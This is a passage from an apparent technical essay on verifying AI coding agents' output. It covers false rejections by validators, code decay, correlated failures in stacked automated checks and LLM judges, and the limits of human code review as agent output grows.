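The agents still could not see the tests, but a test's name can help locate the error. In the cleo case, one failing test was called "test_argument_decorator", which points to the marker the agent had just rewritten. A person with no tests can give the same kind of help by describing what happened, such as "a $600 refund went through without approval" instead of "refunds are broken". However, the agent changes more code when it knows the test names, and about 12% of those repair rounds broke a test that had been passing, compared with 5 to 7% for the bare message.

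Mistaken rejections do little harm if they are rare. In one test, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra worked through 100 chains while a program rejected some of their correct submissions at random. About 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the code working. When the program rejected one correct submission in ten, completion was at most 2 percentage points lower than with no mistaken rejections. When it rejected half of them, GPT-5.6's completion fell from 60% to 47%, close to the 44% it achieved with no messages, and unnecessary repairs took up about a third of its model calls.

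These chains also ran as continuous conversations. A mistaken rejection is more dangerous when each repair starts afresh. In the runs of this kind completed so far, mistaken rejections broke working code in 3.5 to 11.4% of cases. For Opus 5.5, rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled the benefit of the true messages.

The strict reviewers are therefore a poor source for the message. They reject about half of all correct work, and at that rate most of the benefit disappears. They would also miss 40 to 55% of the real errors. Lenient reviewers would raise few false alarms but miss most errors. A team gains more by running the feature itself, along with the checks for earlier requests, before sending the next request.

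### Decay that tests do not show

Hidden tests check a fixed list of behaviours. As Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge, the tests do not measure whether the code does what the user wanted or whether anyone can read it. Code can pass every test and still become harder to change with each request.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of decay in programs that agents wrote from scratch and then extended over three to eight stages, with 36 problems and 196 stages in total. It measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate erosion, each function is weighted by the number of independent paths through it multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions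 with more than ten paths.

For example, a program might have one function with 16 paths and 100 lines (weight 160) and eight functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each (weight 20 each). Erosion here is the large function's share of the total weight, 160/320, or 50%. If an agent adds every new rule to the large function, erosion rises even when all the rules work.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Agents told to write clean code started with better code, but it then decayed at the same rate. Correctness was also poor. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages.

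It is less clear how much this decay harms later work. BOBA-Bench found that agents built on correct agent-written code almost as well as on the developers' code, and the gap did not widen steadily between 4 and 14 requests. However, its agents extended existing projects, while those in *SlopCodeBench* had to build on designs they had chosen themselves. Orlanski and colleagues also found that the average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, but later stages involve more code, so decay may not be the cause.

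## When a second automated check helps

A team that doubts its validator can add a second and accept a change only if both accept it. This helps to the extent that the second validator catches defects the first one misses.

Suppose each validator passes 30% of defective changes, and their misses are independent. Two validators would then both pass 9% of defective changes (30% of 30%), and three would all pass 2.7%. Of the 200 defective changes in the earlier illustration, 60 would pass one check, 18 would pass two, and about 5 would pass all three. If the misses were in fact independent, a few mediocre checks could together catch as many defects as one excellent check.

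Even independent validators would help little if they were lenient. Most of the reviewers in BOBA-Bench accepted 77 to 95% of wrong implementations, and two independent checks with those rates would still both accept 59 to 90% of them. Adding validators also increases false rejections. If each validator accepts 95% of correct changes, three independent ones will all accept only 86%.

Independence is also hard to achieve. If two agents base their verdicts on the test suite that omits the approval rule, both will pass the faulty refund code. This is a *correlated failure*, in which two checks miss the same defect more often than they would by chance.

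### Defects that survive one check tend to survive the next

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how correlation affects a series of checks that must all accept. Some defects are easier to miss than others, so each defect has its own chance, α, of passing any one check. This chance may be close to 0 for a syntax error and close to 1 for a missing business rule. A validator's false-pass rate is the average of α over all the defects it receives.

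Suppose 150 of the 200 defects are obvious, with an α of 10%, and 50 are subtle, with an α of 90%. The first check passes 15 obvious defects and 45 subtle ones, for a total of 60, or 30%, as before. But three-quarters of those 60 are subtle, so the second check receives a harder set of defects. It passes 1 or 2 of the obvious ones and about 40 of the subtle ones. Together the two checks pass about 42 defects, or 21%. If their errors were independent, they would pass 18, or 9%.

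The general formula follows the same steps. A defect with chance α passes k checks with probability α^k. Let m_k be the average of α^k over all defects, which is the share of defects that pass all k checks. Let p0 be the share of work that is correct before any checking, and assume for now that the validator never rejects correct work. Correct work that passes then makes up p0 of everything submitted, and defective work that passes makes up (1 − p0)·m_k. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

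r_k = p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0)·m_k)

If every defect has the same α, the checks are independent and m_k is α^k. If α varies between defects, then from the second check onwards m_k is larger than the mean α raised to the power k.

For two checks, the size of the difference depends only on the correlation between two verdicts on the same defect. A correlation of 0 means independence, and a correlation of 1 means that each defect either always passes or never does. With a false-pass rate a and a correlation ρ, two checks pass

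m_2 = a² + ρ·a·(1 − a)

With a = 30% and ρ = 0.3, that is 9% + 6.3% = 15.3% of defects. For more than two checks, the answer also depends on how α is distributed. Han assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The table uses Han's example, in which half of the incoming work is correct.

| Checks | Defects that pass all checks, if independent | Defects that pass all checks, correlation 0.3 | Accepted work that is correct, if independent | Accepted work that is correct, correlation 0.3 |
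|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Using three correlated checks instead of one raises the correct share of accepted work from 77% to 91%, which may make the extra checks well worth running. But a team that measures one check and assumes independence will expect 0.2% of accepted work to be defective after five checks, when the true figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. After ten checks, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 3,000. Each added check also removes a smaller share of the remaining defects than the one before. Going from five checks to ten divides the surviving defects by 2.7, whereas independent checks would divide them by about 400.

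### The ceiling that a blind spot sets

In the table, every defect has at least a small chance of being caught on each check. Defects in a blind spot have none, because their α is 1. If 10% of defects lie in a blind spot, m_k can never fall below 0.1, however many checks the team adds. With half of the incoming work correct, the correct share of accepted work can't rise above

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90.9%

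This ceiling doesn't depend on how well the validator catches other defects. A validator that caught everything outside the blind spot would reach 91% after one check, and further checks wouldn't raise it. A better generator would raise the ceiling to 97.6% if 80% of incoming work were correct and the blind spot still covered 10% of the defects.

A second check can raise the highest reliability achievable with the same generator only if it catches errors the first check consistently misses, so rerunning the same validator or adding one that misses the same errors doesn't help.

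### When another check does harm

So far the validator has accepted all correct work. Real validators reject some of it, and they may repeatedly reject the same valid but unusual code. In Han's second example, the validator passes 30% of defects on average, with the same spread as before, but accepts only 67% of correct work. Half of the incoming work is again correct. The share of accepted work that is correct is 69.0% after one check and peaks at 78.7% after five. It then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty, lower than after one check.

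The decline starts because another check helps only if it accepts the remaining correct work more often than the remaining defects. After five checks in this example, most of the remaining defects are ones the validator is likely to accept. By Han's formulas, a sixth check would accept 77.7% of the remaining defects but only 76.5% of the remaining correct work. The first five checks have already rejected 82% of the correct work.

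This is mainly a problem with strict validators. If the validator accepted each correct change with 95% probability, then by the same calculation accepted work would keep improving for about 30 checks, far more than anyone is likely to run.

If every attempt has the same chances, letting the generator try again after each rejection leaves the correct share of passed work unchanged, as with a single check, so the decline after the fifth check remains. Han's suggestion that, with retries, false rejections only cause delays therefore doesn't seem right.

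Han has tested the model on synthetic data only. In one test, Han fitted the model to program-generated verdicts with a known correlation and predicted the result of five checks to within 0.1 percentage points. This confirms that the estimation method works if real validators behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't show that they do or that 0.3 is a typical correlation. The model also gives each defect one α that applies to every check, which suits repeated runs of one validator better than a mixture of different ones.

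### How often separately written programs fail together

Research on correlated failure began long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After the programs passed 200 random acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

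The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would have been about 126. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistake in the part of the task that involved deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete grasp of geometry, not the specification, which an earlier project had debugged. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so the students' common training is unlikely to explain them.

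Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend beyond this one small problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

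Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, so Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined failure independence again with twelve models. The models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. They counted a group as reliable on a problem only if the majority was right on every test.

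Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That is 0.44 of the gain that independent failures would have given. Voting among three achieved almost the same fraction, 0.43, so two more programs hardly changed it. The fraction depended on what varied within the group:

| What the programs share or vary | Fraction of the independent gain, three programs | Fraction of the independent gain, five programs |
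|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Varying the model therefore helped most and varying the prompt least. The choice of models also mattered. Groups of five programs from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.69 of the independent gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The strongest pair that included it scored 0.97.

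Programs that appear to fail differently can still share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used only overall quantities, such as the grid's size, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid.

Contest problems are small and well specified, and the study left out the largest models. Its definition of independence also treats all tests as equally hard, so some programs may have failed together only because certain tests are hard for everyone. The reason doesn't matter to a team that relies on the vote, because the majority is wrong either way.

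### From shared mistakes to shared misses

Redundant programs that vote on a result get it wrong when most of them make the same mistake, whereas a series of validators passes a defect when all of them overlook a mistake the generator made. Noticing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, so a correlation measured among programs may not hold for validators.

The distinction disappears when a validator works out its own answer and compares it with the generator's, as an agent does when it writes its own expected values for a test. The validator is then in effect a second program, and if it misreads the requirement in the same way as the generator, the two answers will match.

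Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this kind of agreement occurs. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

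Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that replaces its validator with a stronger model may therefore get one that shares more of the generator's mistakes. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this agreement, because accurate models will agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

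Kim and colleagues also used each company's most accurate model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched their own. They underestimated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a correct answer to a question it got wrong itself.

These numbers cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't measure the chance that a second model misses a defect the first one missed. They also come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from code review.

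### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured correlation among models acting as judges. The nine judges came from seven companies and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

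To express the correlation as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. Five of the nine were already worth 1.96.

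The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed little of that gap. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a team would need labelled examples to know which judge is best.

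Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would be expected to be unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the panel worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced that to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of all.

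Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the human majority on them isn't necessarily wrong. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. In a separate test, where the judges chose the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

Kohli cautions that correlation may differ in code review. The number of votes also describes a majority vote, not a series of checks that must all accept. As a rough estimate for such a series, if each of two checks has a false-pass rate of 30% and the correlation is still 0.39, both pass about 17% of defects, compared with 9% if the checks were independent.

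### A second review by a different model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied what happens when one model writes the work and a different one reviews it. The experiment used 30 pieces of work in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors (150 in all), such as false statements, internal contradictions and missing functions.

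Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed this work under four conditions, including in the original conversation and in a fresh session. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed it with and without the original request. Each of the ten conditions had 90 reviews. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 did not score statistically significantly higher than a fresh session of Claude, the model that had written the work. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of findings that match a planted error, were 32.3% and 28.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, was no improvement, scoring 24.0% when it saw the original request. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation gave the lowest score, 21.7%, which was the only one significantly different from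 the fresh session's.

For a team choosing a second check, the results for pairs of reviews matter more:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice (29 pieces of work) | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 (same 29 pieces) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

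The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude sessions did (95% interval 6.7 to 22). It found only about 4 points more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Much of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from combining different models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer found only two more errors, an increase of 1.3 points.

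The two models in the mixed pair tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have escaped both, but 65 did. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.31, almost the same as in Han's example. The match is a coincidence, but the measured correlation suggests that 0.3 is plausible for two different models reviewing the same work.

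Song reports several weaknesses in the experiment. The same-model reviews varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. The figures for pairs come from a favourable combination of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45 to 57% of the errors and same-model pairs found 30 to 43%. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, but the matching program compared their words with Korean descriptions, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Nobody checked the matches by hand. Song also left out one set of 30 same-model reviews because most of their wording appeared in the script that had written the files.

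A check on data from another benchmark found almost no difference between mixed and same-model pairs (0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2). The check used models from early 2024, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

A second review also brings more false alarms. In both the fresh Claude sessions and the GPT-5.4 reviews, about seven in ten findings matched no planted error. Some may be real defects that nobody planted, but a person or another agent still has to sort through all the unmatched findings.

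The better choice of reviewer may depend on the type of work. A fresh session of Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%), but GPT-5.4 was well ahead on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song didn't test these differences for significance, and each is based on ten pieces of work.

### What to change first

A team with room for one more automated check should first look for one that uses a different source of evidence. If that isn't possible, the team should use a different model or, failing that, a different prompt.

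The preference for evidence over models is based on reasoning and hasn't been measured. Two models that read the same code and requirement can find only what is visible there. No model could have learned from the code that Meiklejohn's production machine lacked timezone files, but checking the running system would have revealed that no show was ever marked as live. Han likewise recommends external sources of truth and tool-based checks, along with different models, but doesn't rank these options and didn't test any of them.

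Two results described earlier are consistent with the argument. The maintainers' tests rejected about a third of the Opus 4.7 security patches that had stopped the crash, and DeployBench's search for the experiment's outputs caught runs that had looked fine in the log. In both cases, new evidence revealed failures that an earlier check had missed. But neither study had a second model check the same work, so they don't show whether new evidence or a second model would have caught more failures for the same cost.

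For the refund feature, a team can choose from at least four sources. One is *static analysis*, in which a tool applies fixed rules to the code without running it.

| Source of evidence | A second check on the refund code (illustrative) | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Submit a $600 refund without approval in a test copy of the shop | Amounts and routes that nobody tries |
| System state | Compare the payments table with the list of approvals every night | Faults that no refund has yet triggered |
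| Static analysis | Require every path to the payment function to pass through the approval function | An approval function with the wrong limit |
| Hidden tests | Run tests that someone wrote from the approval rule before the agent started | Requirements that the rule leaves out |

A check that draws on a new source may still not be independent of the generator. If the generator chooses which refunds to try, its misreading of the rule will shape the execution check too. People who write hidden tests can also misread the rule in the same way as the generator, just as some of Knight and Leveson's students shared a misunderstanding.

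Some measurements support changing the model rather than the prompt, though few of them concern validators. The clearest come from Nogueira and colleagues, who studied redundant programs. Kohli found that new wording did not help a panel of judges, but also that a different company's model may be nearly as correlated as one from the same company. In a small security audit by Song, three models reviewed two software libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and a designer. Findings overlapped by 23% on average when one model changed its viewpoint, and by 15% when different models took the same viewpoint. The lower overlap favours changing the model, but nobody checked whether the findings were real. A team should therefore test two candidate models on its own work and compare the defects they miss, rather than assume that using a different company's model is enough.

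A prompt can make a large difference when it adds facts that the code does not contain, as the pointed questions in the Vagabond Research experiment did. Adding those facts counts as a change of evidence. The measurements that ranked prompt changes last looked at rewordings of the same request.

A less accurate second check can be the better choice if it catches more of the defects that the first one misses. Suppose the first validator misses 60 of 200 defects. A similar validator that also misses 30% of defects, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, would leave about 31 undetected. A cruder check that misses half of all defects, but only a fifth of those 60, would leave 12.

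## What human review catches, and where it fails

A person can also provide the second check on a change. The case for human review is that a person is likely to miss different defects than a model would, and can consult intentions that nobody wrote down, operate the product, and take responsibility for the result. For example, someone who has worked at the shop for years may ask where the manager's approval went, even if the request to the agent never mentioned it. But a tired reviewer with thirty changes waiting may do none of these things, even if they are able to.

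### Testing the four premises

Some of the best evidence on unwritten intentions comes from a benchmark for AI reviewers in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 1,800 past code changes that each introduced a bug, 1,000 from open-source projects and 800 from one large company. A person had found each bug, either while reviewing the change or after the project merged it. The reviewing agent received the change and the repository as it stood at the time, with no hint that a bug existed, and ranked its findings by severity. It got credit if one of its top five findings matched the known bug.

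Agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can't infer from the changed lines alone. The models may also have been trained on the open-source projects, which would have raised their scores there. Either way, reviewers often need project knowledge that colleagues familiar with the system have but agents, and perhaps new hires, lack.

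An agent can also operate the product, as Anthropic's evaluator did, but agents seldom run anything when they review code. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer on the benchmark, ran code in 9.7% of its turns. People may not run code much during review either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers on how they review agent-written code and found that 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% read the changed lines and 53% concentrated on understanding the approach, none of which requires running the program.

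On the benchmark, Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and missed the rest. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that came to light only after the merge, which had escaped whatever review the project did. A person and an agent together would therefore catch more than either alone. But their misses don't look independent, because the bugs that people had missed were also harder for the agent.

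People and models also differ in what they comment on. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT identified only 10% of the quality improvements that human reviewers had suggested on 179 changes. About 40% of its additional suggestions pointed to meaningful problems. The study compared suggestions about code quality, so it doesn't show how much people and models overlap in the defects they find.

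Being responsible for a defect is different from finding it. Someone who approves 40 changes in a day is responsible for all of them, even those they never opened. Many open-source projects now have policies that, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. A named reviewer may well read more carefully, but none of the studies described here tests that.

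### How many defects people catch

Yang and colleagues don't report the share of defects that human reviewers catch, and it can't be calculated from their data. They took separate samples of the bugs found before and after merging, then cut both to the same size, so the ratio between the two is meaningless. Neither sample includes bugs that nobody noticed.

Their data cover 8,639 discussions from human code reviews, excluding comments that were very short, written by bots or rejected. Only 865, or 10%, concerned a bug that the code's author then fixed. The rest covered matters such as style, naming and tests, or concerns that the author had cleared up or declined. So finding defects is only one of the things people do in a review.

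Code review began as formal inspection, in which people with assigned roles met to examine code together. Review today is less formal, usually with a few reviewers who comment when they have time. Yang and colleagues cite older research that associated greater participation in review with fewer defects after release. This correlation supports review in general, but it doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch.

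Reviewers are also inconsistent, as METR found when maintainers approved only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

Even without a measured rate for human reviewers, a team can work out how many defects a person must catch to do better than a model. In BOBA-Bench, Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong implementations, so a person would have to reject more than 23% of them to do better. The strictest reviewer in the experiment by Shen and colleagues accepted 45% of wrong changes, so a person would have to reject more than 55% of those. I know of no reason to think people can't do this, but these studies didn't give people the same test.

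The best AI reviewers look stronger on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, where Opus 5 found 71.9% of the open-source bugs. But reviewers can list up to five findings for each change, which is easier than giving a correct verdict. The benchmark doesn't penalise unfounded findings, so someone still has to sort through each list.

### How people review changes written by agents

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines the public record of 33,596 changes that AI agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The record shows no review for 61% of the changes. Agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

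Those figures suggest that people wave agents' work through, but the comparison with human authors doesn't support that. Duma and colleagues also looked at the repositories for which they had changes of both kinds:

| In the same repositories | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Some human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
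| Only people took part (share of reviewed changes) | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that give an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part in reviews equally often whether a person or an agent had written the change, but they took part in different ways. On agent-written changes, about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this", and people rarely reviewed without an agent also taking part.

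Duma and colleagues counted a silent approval as no review, so some of the "unreviewed" changes may have had a careful reader. But they counted remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") as direct human review. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged changes at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without traceable AI use, and the review rate for changes with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

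### A company where output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It shows what happens when a whole organisation speeds up, which public projects can't. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

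| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the increase. After adjusting for whatever affected all developers in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

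The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If the mean length grew in the same proportion, each reviewer faced roughly three and a half times as many lines.

By a rough calculation from these shares, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

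Changes also had to wait for human review. He and colleagues found that, after allowing for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster on average than people's. This may be partly because the agents had easier tasks, which the study suggests as a reason Codex's changes merged especially fast.

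### What flat revert rates show

At this company, the share of changes that were *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly while human review decreased. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, since many plainly broken changes would have led to more reverts.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence about defects in general. Nobody reverts a change until someone notices the problem, and the unapproved refunds could go unnoticed for months. Even then, a developer would probably add the missing approval check rather than revert the change. The rate also understates reverts when the number of changes is growing, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Suppose 1,000 changes in one month lead to 20 reverts in the next, when developers submit 1,200 changes. The revert rate is then 1.7%, although 2% of the original changes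 were reverted.

Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, though they describe that check as coarse.

Flat revert rates could therefore have different explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may never have caught many defects that would have led to a revert, or more defects may have shipped unnoticed.

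### Automation bias

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's verdict instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer who sees "all checks pass" on the refund change may not ask what the checks were. The bias is hard to observe in company records, because a silent approval looks the same whether the reviewer read the change closely, trusted the machine or ran out of time. The extra silent approvals in the study by He and colleagues could have any of these explanations.

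In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-generated review as a starting point. Those who had one concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems than the others but did not find a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time. This is the closest experiment here to a test of how a "pass" affects reviewers, but it gave them a list of problems instead. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same changes with planted defects and show a "pass" to only one group.

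This shows that a machine's output can redirect a reviewer's attention, but not how a bare "pass" affects reviewers, since a pass doesn't direct them to any part of the work. They might search less thoroughly everywhere, or they might ignore it. The AI reviews also came from 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably point to more of the serious defects, but reviewers who follow it would still be likely to overlook any defects it misses.

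Other evidence suggests that reviewers can miss problems in code that looks plausible. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 51% of developers said they had difficulty spotting problems in such code. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites interview studies in which developers often trusted AI suggestions too much and became less vigilant, especially about security, when the code looked plausible.

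A second human reviewer could have a similar effect if each reviewer assumes that the other has read the code properly. None of these studies measures that. A reviewer who simply approves whatever a colleague has approved catches no additional defects, but two reviewers can each be somewhat less careful and still catch more together than one careful reviewer would alone. As an illustration, suppose one careful reviewer working alone misses 40% of defects. If two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the pair still does better as long as each misses less than about 57%.

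### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon reportedly turned to human review after a series of outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure. The newspaper's report, preserved on a mailing list as *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, states that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

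In a public statement, Amazon denied press reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

The two sides also disagree about AI's part in the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as listing, under "contributing factors", new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, adds that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before the meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

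A contributing factor, as distinct from a cause, is one of several conditions that made an incident more likely or more damaging, and removing it might not have prevented the incident. In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon treats the weakness in its systems as the cause and calls it unrelated to AI. Someone else could reasonably count the bad advice as a cause too, but neither account shows that AI-written code brought the site down.

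A senior engineer asked to sign off might have stopped the engineer if they knew that the wiki was out of date, but might have just signed if they had a long queue. Amazon later began a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which cites Business Insider. These reports give no results for either measure, so they suggest that a large company turned to human review but don't show whether it worked.

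### Does review scale?

Critics of routine human review argue that people can't read code as fast as agents write it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers said that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

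The critics can add that much human review happens in name only. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source changes written by a person with AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members.

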